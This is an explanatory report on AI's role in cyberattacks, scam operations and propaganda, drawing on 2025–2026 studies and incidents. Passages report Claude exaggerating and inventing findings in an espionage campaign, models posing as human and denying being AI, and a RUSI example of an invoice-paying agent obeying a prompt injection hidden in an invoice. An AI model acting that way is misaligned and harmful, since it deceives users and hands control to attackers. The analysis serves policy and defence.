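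### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anyone can join the forums in the study, so the data mostly leave out professional gangs, invitation-only groups and state hackers. Some conversations may also have moved to Telegram or Discord. Hughes and colleagues argue that if these groups had found something transformative, tools and guides based on it would have reached the forums by now. That is plausible for gangs that sell services, but less so for state hackers, who have salaries and good reasons for secrecy.

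The best-known case from outside the forums is a spying campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. The hackers mostly used existing, freely available tools, which AI coordinated.

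Other security researchers were sceptical, as the journalist Dan Goodin reported that month in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. They pointed to the attack's low success rate and familiar tools, and doubted that attackers were getting so much more from AI than everyone else. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing how capable its product was. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its work.

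These criticisms weaken the claim that AI had become a brilliant hacker more than the claim that it had saved labour. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. Even if each attempt were half as likely to succeed, there would be 2.5 to 5 times as many successes. This result depends heavily on Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the work, and the gain would be smaller if that estimate left out the time people spent checking false findings.

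### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The campaign did not immediately lead to a visible wave of similar attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns agents that run inside software originally built for security teams to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency judged that these tools exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly,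 learn from failures at once and cost little to run. The effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported a dramatic increase in breaches in October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Many put the increase at 30% to 100%, compared with either a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, separately reported that requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled.

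The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. That comparison exaggerates the rise in demand, because a firm near its limit turns away few cases in normal times but almost all the extra cases in a surge. A firm that can take 100 cases refuses five if it receives 105. If demand doubles to 210, it refuses 110, or 22 times as many. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, adds that not all security companies agree that the industry is struggling to keep up.

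Governments have also blamed AI for particular attacks. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November, and the Canadian government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure, as Kobie reports. Neither statement measures how much attacks increased.

The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups are using one of the tools the NCSC named. According to Martin, the same tool was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

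None of these sources proves how much of the increase AI caused. But they cover different countries and organisations, and the NCSC bases its judgment on the tools attackers used as well as the number of attacks. AI is therefore a more convincing explanation here than for the earlier rise in ransomware, where Bengio and colleagues thought its role was probably secondary.

### Whether the findings conflict

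The forum study found little disruption, while the autumn reports describe a surge. They cover different people and months, and measure different things.

| Source | Who it covers | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | What they say about tools, skill and income |
| Anthropic | One state-backed group | 2025 | AI's share of the work |
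| NCSC | Organisations reporting incidents in Britain | Since September 2026 | Attacks and the tools behind them |
| Reuters survey | 16 security, technology and insurance firms | October 2026 | Increase in breaches |

The forum data end about two months before the rise began, so neither refutes the other. Attacks can also increase because the same criminals each make more attempts. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would give a wider range of people access to intrusion tools by 2027, but the autumn figures do not show how many attackers were new.

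The autumn attacks fit much of the theory behind the forum study. Hughes and colleagues argue that criminals rarely invent technology but readily adapt other people's mature tools, and the agents in the NCSC's report run on software that the security industry built. But the attacks weaken the study's argument that a useful technique would have created a visible market on the forums, because nobody needs to sell a good tool there when it is free and legal to download. The researchers had seen something similar on a small scale, when forum users who asked for certain bots were told to use mainstream AI products instead.

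The NCSC finds the new attacks "noisy" and easy to detect, yet they increased. This also counts against the view of SaferAI's simulated experts that the risk of detection would limit the number of attempts. Attackers may accept detection if an attempt takes few resources and the police are unlikely to reach them. Some AI-run attacks may also be harder to notice. Control Risks, a consultancy, observes that much of the activity in the 2025 espionage campaign would have looked like routine work to a traditional security team.

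### Labour per attempt and the work that remains

The constraint that weakened in autumn 2026 was the human labour each attempt requires. Loui describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and asked an agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a weakness. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to AI.

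Skill still mattered in the Argentine case. The agent supplied skill that the attacker's instructions lacked, but the surrounding software also contained a lot of expertise, and CyberScoop emphasises that these systems are most dangerous when combined with human expertise. Criminals had already been buying other people's skill in the form of ready-made tools for two decades. Those tools can now do more of the work, so the operator can know less. A single success also doesn't show how many beginners tried the same thing and failed.

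An attacker who wants money has to deal with the victim after breaking in, even if CyberScoop is right that attackers face no meaningful financial or resource constraint in deciding whom to target. In an invented example, a gang can work 400 hours a month. Each attempt to break in takes 18 hours, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success requires another 20 hours of negotiation and administration. An attempt therefore takes 18 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 hours on average, which allows 20 attempts and two successes a month.

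If AI cuts the break-in work to one hour per attempt, the average total time per attempt falls to three hours. The gang can then make about 133 attempts a month and break into about 13 organisations. Dealing with victims takes two-thirds of its time, up from a tenth. Even if the break-in work took no time, the gang could handle only 20 victims a month.

Something like this may already be happening. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that the October wave overloaded both ransomware gangs and the companies that help their victims. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* describes attackers with so many victims that they had no time to collect ransoms. These reports are thin evidence, and a gang might claim to be busy as a negotiating tactic. But they match what the six-stage account predicts when one bottleneck eases but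 another remains.

As with victims who refuse to pay, this limits the gang's income more than it limits the damage. The limit may also be temporary. AI agents already handled the negotiation in the JadePuffer attack, although mistakes left the victim with little reason to pay.

The shortage of labour now affects defenders too. Companies like Sygnia depend on experienced investigators, and a victim who cannot hire one may take longer to remove the attacker. In the six-stage account, overloaded defenders make it easier for a technique to spread. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, though AI might eventually help investigators as much as attackers.

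The NCSC says that basic security practice could still prevent nearly all the attacks by AI agents it has seen, because the agents are exploiting known weaknesses that organisations could have fixed. Many of these weaknesses survived because no attacker had time to look for them. An old server that nobody had examined for years was fairly safe when a person had to find it, but it is much less safe when an agent can check every machine a company has connected to the internet.

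Organisations with strong defences have lost much less of their protection, at least against the tools in these reports. That may change with newer models, which the NCSC described in December as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*. Attackers' motives have changed less. In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Most criminals want money, which a successful break-in does not by itself provide.

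## Finding victims and moving the money in fraud

Fraudsters can persuade victims to send them money instead of breaking into anything. This takes a lot of conversation, and the fraudsters still have to cash out afterwards. AI has made the conversation much easier, but it has helped less with cashing out.

### From first message to spendable money

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in South-East Asia, many of them survivors of trafficking. They divide the scam into a "hook", a "line" and a "sinker".

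In the hook, or first contact, workers send openers such as a text that seems meant for someone else. They ask whoever answers about their job, family and investments, and drop people who seem poor or suspicious. The constraints are the workers' time and the number of people willing to talk to a stranger. AI translates the messages, and some operations have tried using it to vary the greetings.

During the line, the slow stage of the scam, workers send the victim friendly messages every day for weeks or months while posing as an invented, usually wealthy person. Labour is again the constraint, since each worker can keep up only so many relationships. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish, translate or draft replies. They also described face-swapping software for short video calls. A person still copied and pasted the text, and no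 insider reported an operation that had automated the whole stage.

A senior specialist takes over for the final stage, called the sinker. The victim joins a fake trading site, which a gang could buy for a little over $200, according to one former worker. The site displays large profits and often pays out a small withdrawal to win the victim's trust. When the victim later tries to withdraw more, the scammers invent taxes and fees. Insiders consistently said that gangs give this stage only to their best people, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. The constraint is therefore the small supply of these specialists, whom AI had not replaced.

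A fraud gang still has to move the proceeds. According to *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), the money typically passes through the bank accounts of money mules, into cryptocurrency, between digital wallets and through private brokers before it re-enters the banking system. The gang therefore needs accounts that will accept the money and stay open long enough to pass it on. AI can help fake the identity documents needed to open them.

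### The workforce in the compounds

OHCHR cites estimates of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries. About three-quarters of known scam compounds are in the Mekong region, where the industry is worth $43.8 billion a year by one estimate. Some compounds cover more than 500 acres and have shops, restaurants and armed guards. Recruiters deceived most of the workers about the job or its conditions, and survivors describe torture, debt bondage and managers who sold them from one compound to another.

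Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar worked on the hook and the line. Nearly all of that work is typing, so AI could in principle replace most of the workforce. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to AI models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

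Dividing the Mekong estimate by the number of workers gives roughly $146,000 per worker per year. This is only a rough guide, because the two estimates do not cover exactly the same area. It suggests that gangs would gain more from using AI to let each worker handle more victims than from saving on workers' food and housing.

Automation would also protect gangs from raids, because a gang that used AI on rented computers to talk to victims would have no compound for police to raid and no captives who could escape and testify. In February 2025, authorities released some 7,000 people from compounds on the Thailand-Myanmar border within about two weeks. Observers told OHCHR that after such raids the centres often reopen or move, and quickly find new recruits.

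### AI compared with human scammers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust as well as a person could. They asked 22 volunteers to spend a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its software delayed replies, added typing errors and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The human partners had six hours of training based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

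Volunteers gave the AI a higher combined trust score than the human partners (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the humans' app, or about ten people compared with four. The researchers call the difference in installs significant, but with so few people, it would be significant on an exact test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, which may have affected the result.

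The human partners were university staff, not experienced criminals under threat of violence, so the trial may understate what real scammers achieve. It also provides little evidence about the hook, because the researchers had told the volunteers to keep chatting. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. The result is still good evidence that models that are now old could do much of the work of the line stage. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener", while a worker with dozens of victims has little time to listen to each one.

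Safeguards did little to stop this use. Models from three companies, instructed to pose as human, denied being AI every time they were asked ordinary questions such as "Are you a bot?" A Meta filter flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting conversations. The messages at this stage are friendly, and the request for money comes later, probably from a person.

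### Why more conversation may not bring equally more money

Making scam conversations cheaper raises losses only if there are more people to persuade. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explained that sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering each reply takes time, and most people who reply never pay. An implausible opening story saves scammers effort because mainly the most gullible people respond to it.

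When conversation becomes cheaper, scammers can profitably pursue people who are less likely to pay. In an invented example, 1,000 people answer a scammer. Ten of them each have a 20% chance of paying, 90 have a 2% chance and 900 have a 0.1% chance. Each victim loses $10,000. The scammer can tell the groups apart and pursues anyone whose expected payment exceeds the cost of the conversation.

| Cost per conversation | People pursued | Expected victims | Expected losses |
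|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | 2.0 | $20,000 |
| $50 | 100 | 3.8 | $38,000 |
| $5 | 1,000 | 4.7 | $47,000 |

If each conversation costs a hundredth as much, a scammer can hold a hundred times as many for the same $5,000, but victims' losses only slightly more than double. If rival gangs approach the same people, each gang gains even less.

Data from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, fit this pattern. According to Investment Executive, scam operations that had visibly paid suppliers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for other operations. They generated 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. They therefore had nine times as many transfers a day but took about 4.5 times as much money, which is about half as much per transfer if the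 operations lasted equally long. However, one victim may make many transfers, so these figures don't directly measure how hard it is to find new victims.

INTERPOL (2026) states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The ratio matches the Chainalysis figures and may come from them, but those figures measure revenue, not profit. Large, successful gangs may also be more likely to buy AI tools, which could explain the difference.

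People also become wary, as romance scammers complained on the criminal forums. Wariness seems to protect people more before they trust the scammer than afterwards. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% did not know they were being deceived, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Some people who do find out then lose more money to a "recovery scam", in which a criminal offers to recover the money already lost.

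The supply of victims is limited but not close to running out. Machine translation lets a gang approach people whose language its workers don't speak. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, 59% more than the year before. AI can therefore increase total losses substantially, even if each extra conversation earns less.

### Mules and banks as the narrow stage

In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley concluded that stolen bank passwords sold for so little because criminals had plenty of opportunities to steal money but few ways to keep it. A thief with a password can send money to another account, but the bank can trace the transfer and reverse it. The thief therefore needs a mule to receive the money, withdraw it and forward it by an irreversible method, such as a cash wire service.

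When the bank reverses the first transfer, it takes the money back from the mule. American account holders usually recover their losses, so the loss falls on the mule, and few people would do this twice. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the supply of mules, not passwords, limited the number of thefts, so mule supply is the narrowest stage in the throughput formula.

Their argument applies less strongly to romance scams. The victim approved the payment, so the bank has less reason to reverse it, and the victim may not complain for weeks, so a mule's account can stay open longer. Reusing an account is still risky. In March 2025, a buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving a fake email about a property purchase. The account's owner was also a scam victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. When a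 city office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account in April, the receiving bank flagged the payment and the sending bank recalled it.

Spam sellers once faced a similar constraint because they needed banks to process card payments. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software in the study. A seller could replace a blocked website cheaply, but finding another willing bank took longer and cost more. Later research found that complaints to card companies could disrupt the trade by getting the sellers' payment accounts closed. Romance scammers have more freedom, because a victim who trusts them will pay by whatever method they suggest.

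### Cryptocurrency and faked identities

Cryptocurrency lets victims pay in a form that no bank can reverse. It accounted for $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment fraud in 2025. Criminals who use stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, also avoid the risk that the money will lose value while they move it.

Gangs can also hire specialists to launder the money. An advisory from the US Senate Banking Committee cites two estimates of how much cryptocurrency Chinese laundering networks processed in 2025: over $16 billion from Chainalysis and over $100 billion from TRM Labs. The sixfold gap shows how hard this stage is to measure, but even the lower figure means gangs can move far more money than a few recruited mules could handle.

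However, cryptocurrency has also given authorities and companies new ways to trace and block criminals' money. Most transactions leave a public record, and companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them. In November 2023, the issuer Tether froze about $225 million linked to a romance-baiting and trafficking network. In October 2025, US authorities seized 127,000 bitcoins, worth about $14 billion, in a case against the Cambodian businessman Chen Zhi. Victims usually have to buy cryptocurrency with money from a bank, and criminals who want to buy property or cars often have to convert it back.

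Faked identity checks could ease the shortage of mules, because a gang can open an account in an invented person's name without recruiting anyone. In 2024, a journalist at 404 Media used a $15 picture of a fake identity document to pass the checks at a cryptocurrency exchange. Later that year, the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned that criminals were using AI-altered documents to open accounts for fraud proceeds. City of London Police, who lead Britain's work on fraud, have reports from victims who believe criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security.

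These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. The check at account opening is also only the first one. A new account that receives a large sum and empties within minutes looks suspicious whether or not its owner is real. Some gangs still avoid accounts by sending couriers to collect cash or gold from victims' homes. The FBI received about 725 complaints about such couriers in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. The use of couriers suggests that moving large sums electronically remains difficult or risky.

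### Payment delays and liability for losses

Speed matters because a bank can freeze only what is still in the account. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to stop payments in 3,900 cases, and they froze $679 million. That was 58% of the money at stake in those cases, but only about 3% of all reported losses. The method suits frauds that victims notice quickly. Of the 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over, only 64 involved investment fraud, although it cost that age group more than any other crime.

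Delaying a payment gives the victim and the bank more time. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay works best against a scam that depends on panic. It helps less after months of romance-baiting, when victims may insist on the payment or repeat a cover story the scammer gave them.

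Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse most victims of "authorised push payment" fraud, in which somebody tricks a customer into sending money. The rules cap claims at £85,000 and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. The receiving bank therefore loses money if it lets mules open accounts. But the rules do not cover a transfer to a cryptocurrency account that the victim controls, even if the next transfer goes to a criminal.

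Losses from this type of fraud still rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Banks returned £354.3 million, about 61% of the total. Reimbursing victims leaves the criminals with the money, so it reduces crime only if it pushes banks to block more payments.

Australia offers some evidence that stronger defences can reduce losses even while AI improves. Its consumer regulator, the ACCC, runs a national anti-scam centre with banks and other organisations. The ACCC counted A$2.18 billion in reported scam losses in 2025, 7.8% more than in 2024 but 29.7% below the peak in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The figures do not show which measures caused the fall.

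### How much of reported fraud involves AI

Reported fraud losses are growing quickly. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025 to $20.9 billion. In Britain, the national reporting service, Report Fraud, recorded £3.2 billion in the year to March 2026, over a quarter more than the year before, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*. Global totals are much less certain. INTERPOL cites $442 billion for 2025 but calls it "one estimate", according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

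The most widely quoted British figure on AI in fraud is a 370% rise in reports that name AI as a factor. City of London Police, who run Report Fraud, also give the underlying numbers, which rose from 193 to 956 in a year, an increase of 395% rather than 370%. Either percentage is large because the starting number was so low. Losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, which is still only about 0.3% of all reported fraud losses.

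The count also depends on whether victims notice that AI was used. Many of the reports involve fake videos of celebrities endorsing an investment, and a victim may later learn from a public warning that the video was fake. Someone who spent months exchanging messages that ChatGPT had polished would probably never know AI was involved. If the number of AI-enabled frauds stayed the same but the share of victims who recognised the AI rose from 1% to 5%, reports would rise fivefold. Britain also replaced its reporting service during the year, which may have brought in more reports of every kind.

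The FBI's first annual count of AI-related complaints has similar problems. It recorded 22,364 complaints in 2025, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all losses. Total losses grew by about $4.3 billion that year. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, and all of them were new in 2025, they would explain only about a fifth of the growth. The equivalent share in Britain is about 1%.

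These calculations count only cases in which victims mentioned AI, so AI's true contribution could be higher. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that INTERPOL attributes 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa to AI. The gap between 2% and 55% is so wide that it more likely reflects different ways of counting than a real difference between continents.

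To measure AI's effect on fraud, researchers would need to know how much each operation would have stolen without it, and nobody has published such a comparison. Counting scams that use AI would not be enough. The insiders' accounts suggest that nearly every conversation in some compounds now involves ChatGPT, but those compounds were already stealing billions before they had it. Banks' own records show that the overall growth in fraud is not just a product of Britain's new reporting service. Tennant, in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, cites figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, showing a 40% rise in investment scam losses in 2025.

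### Deceiving the agent that pays

Criminals may soon have less need to deceive people. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes how fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose own site had closed. In June, a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. Those shoppers still had to decide whether to buy, but an AI agent with permission to spend money could complete the purchase itself.

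RUSI gives the hypothetical example of a small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to use different bank details, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent complies, and because the owner never sees the payment, they have no chance to feel uneasy and stop it. The fraudster also doesn't have to spend weeks winning the owner's trust.

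Many protections depend on that unease. A warning on a banking screen or a call from the bank works by making a person think again, but an agent may ignore the warning and never receive the call. Agents also make it easier to repeat a successful trick. Hidden text that fools one agent may fool thousands of others running the same model, whereas two people may react differently to the same lie.

British law is unclear about who would bear the loss. A bank must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but the business in RUSI's example had authorised the agent to pay invoices. The newer reimbursement rules apply when a fraudster deceives "a consumer", and do not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software. If neither rule applies, the business bears the loss, and banks have less incentive to prevent the fraud.

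The risk is still small in volume but growing. John Lewis, a British department store, says AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Businesses can limit what an agent may do, for example by letting it pay only existing suppliers, using bank details a person has already checked. That rule would have stopped the fraud in RUSI's example, however convincing the hidden text was. Even without the rule, the fraudster would need an account to receive the money, and thousands of small payments from unrelated businesses would give the receiving bank a reason to check the account.

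## Reaching and persuading the public

A propaganda campaign has to influence many people, whereas a fraud can pay well if it fools one. AI can write the campaign's posts, articles and scripts for almost nothing, but the campaign still needs an audience, credible-looking accounts or outlets, and people inclined to believe what they read.

Russia's Internet Research Agency had plenty of content when it tried to influence the 2016 US election, years before ChatGPT. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans with the posts that had appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, saw the most posts. The study found no meaningful link between seeing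 the posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

### Why three researchers called the fears overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were "overblown". They responded to predictions that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

On quantity, they argued that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds far more falsehood than anyone reads, and a small minority who seek it out account for most of the consumption. Ten times as many false articles would not give those readers more time to read, or give anyone else a reason to start.

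Propagandists could fake photographs with ordinary software before generative AI, but a real photograph with a false caption is often enough. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* explains that polish can even make a clip less effective, because a rough one may look more authentic. Sending a tailored message also requires data about the recipient and a way to deliver it, and generative AI changes neither very much. Even then, most recipients pay no attention to the message.

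In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, told NPR when discussing the company's early cases that AI does not solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

The argument mostly concerns messages that people can scroll past. It is weaker for AI that helps a propagandist get into a trusted outlet or that holds conversations with people.

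### Two covert operations exposed in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes an Iranian and a Russian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

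The same operators used the same AI for the comments and the articles, so poor writing probably doesn't explain why the comments failed. The comments came from accounts with few followers, while the articles reached the readers of real publications, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. A chatbot can write 100 articles in an afternoon, but the operators placed only six or seven a month, and the number of editors willing to accept them was probably the limit. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the published articles often drew little reaction.

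The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. They hired local people, who apparently did not know who they were working for and wrote most of the centre's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to draft internal reports, which discussed wages, hiring and firing.

They also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In another recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

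OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. These ratings reflect how far a campaign's material spreads, not how many people believe it. An official denial suggests that a government thought many people had heard the claim, but the denial also repeats the claim to people who hadn't.

The more successful operation paid for local staff, but two cases are too few to show that the staff caused its success. Protesters in Bolivia may have been more willing to believe the worst about their government. OpenAI thinks that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. But OpenAI has an interest in playing down its product's role, and it cannot see campaigns that run entirely on other companies' models.

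OpenAI's other cases from 2026 also suggest that distribution is the limit on influence campaigns. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a network from China that campaigned against new American data centres and gained no meaningful audience beyond its own accounts. In February, OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that the company concluded the accounts' reach and coordination mattered more than the AI.

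### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Domestic political campaigns can reach an audience more easily because they can openly buy advertising. American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies spending of only about $60,000 that year. AdImpact, which tracks advertising, had forecast $10.8 billion in political ad spending for the whole 2026 cycle, so AI-generated ads probably made up less than 2% of the total.

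The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show people the ads. It doesn't directly measure how many people watched, and it doesn't measure at all whether they changed their minds. It does show that distribution remains expensive even when production is cheap. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI and $137 million spent on them, an average of about $620,000 per ad.

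Most of these ads were ordinary domestic campaigning, and groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of them. The ads also used AI in very different ways. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, some used AI in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a speech he never gave. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI, which Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute to a patchwork of state laws. The 70% figure does not measure how many ads were deceptive, because an undisclosed AI-generated sunset, for example, does not mislead voters about a candidate.

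The election results give little sign that the AI-generated ads worked. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere, as Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and the results can't rule that out.

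Earlier experiments are a better guide to the effect of AI-made ads. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) pooled 59 randomised experiments on presidential campaign ads. On average, an ad moved viewers' opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little between ads or audiences. An AI-made ad that works like any other ad should have a similarly small effect. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology, so later ads may work differently.

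### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Unlike an ad, a conversation can answer the listener's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on conversational persuasion with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after discussing one of 707 issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular side. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

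The leading models in the third experiment moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on average, compared with the control group. A ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that a few people moved a long way and most did not move, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. Roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect therefore came from getting someone to read a short argument attentively, which propagandists struggle to do.

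Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for what makes a model persuasive:

| Change | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open-weight models) | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 |

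The small gain from personal information supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's scepticism about tailored messages. The gain from choosing replies is more worrying. It raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist may not need the best models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, apparently because the models made more factual claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information.

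Later work suggests that these effects are not limited to obscure issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, had chatbots argue for real candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the research from opinions to behaviour.

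### From a paid participant to a voter

Everyone in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had agreed to take part for a fee. They had to stay for only two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, over nine minutes, so people do not seem to find political arguments with AI unpleasant. A campaign, however, must first persuade a stranger to start one. Its effect on average opinion across the whole electorate is roughly:

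average change = share reached × share who talk × effect × share of the effect that lasts

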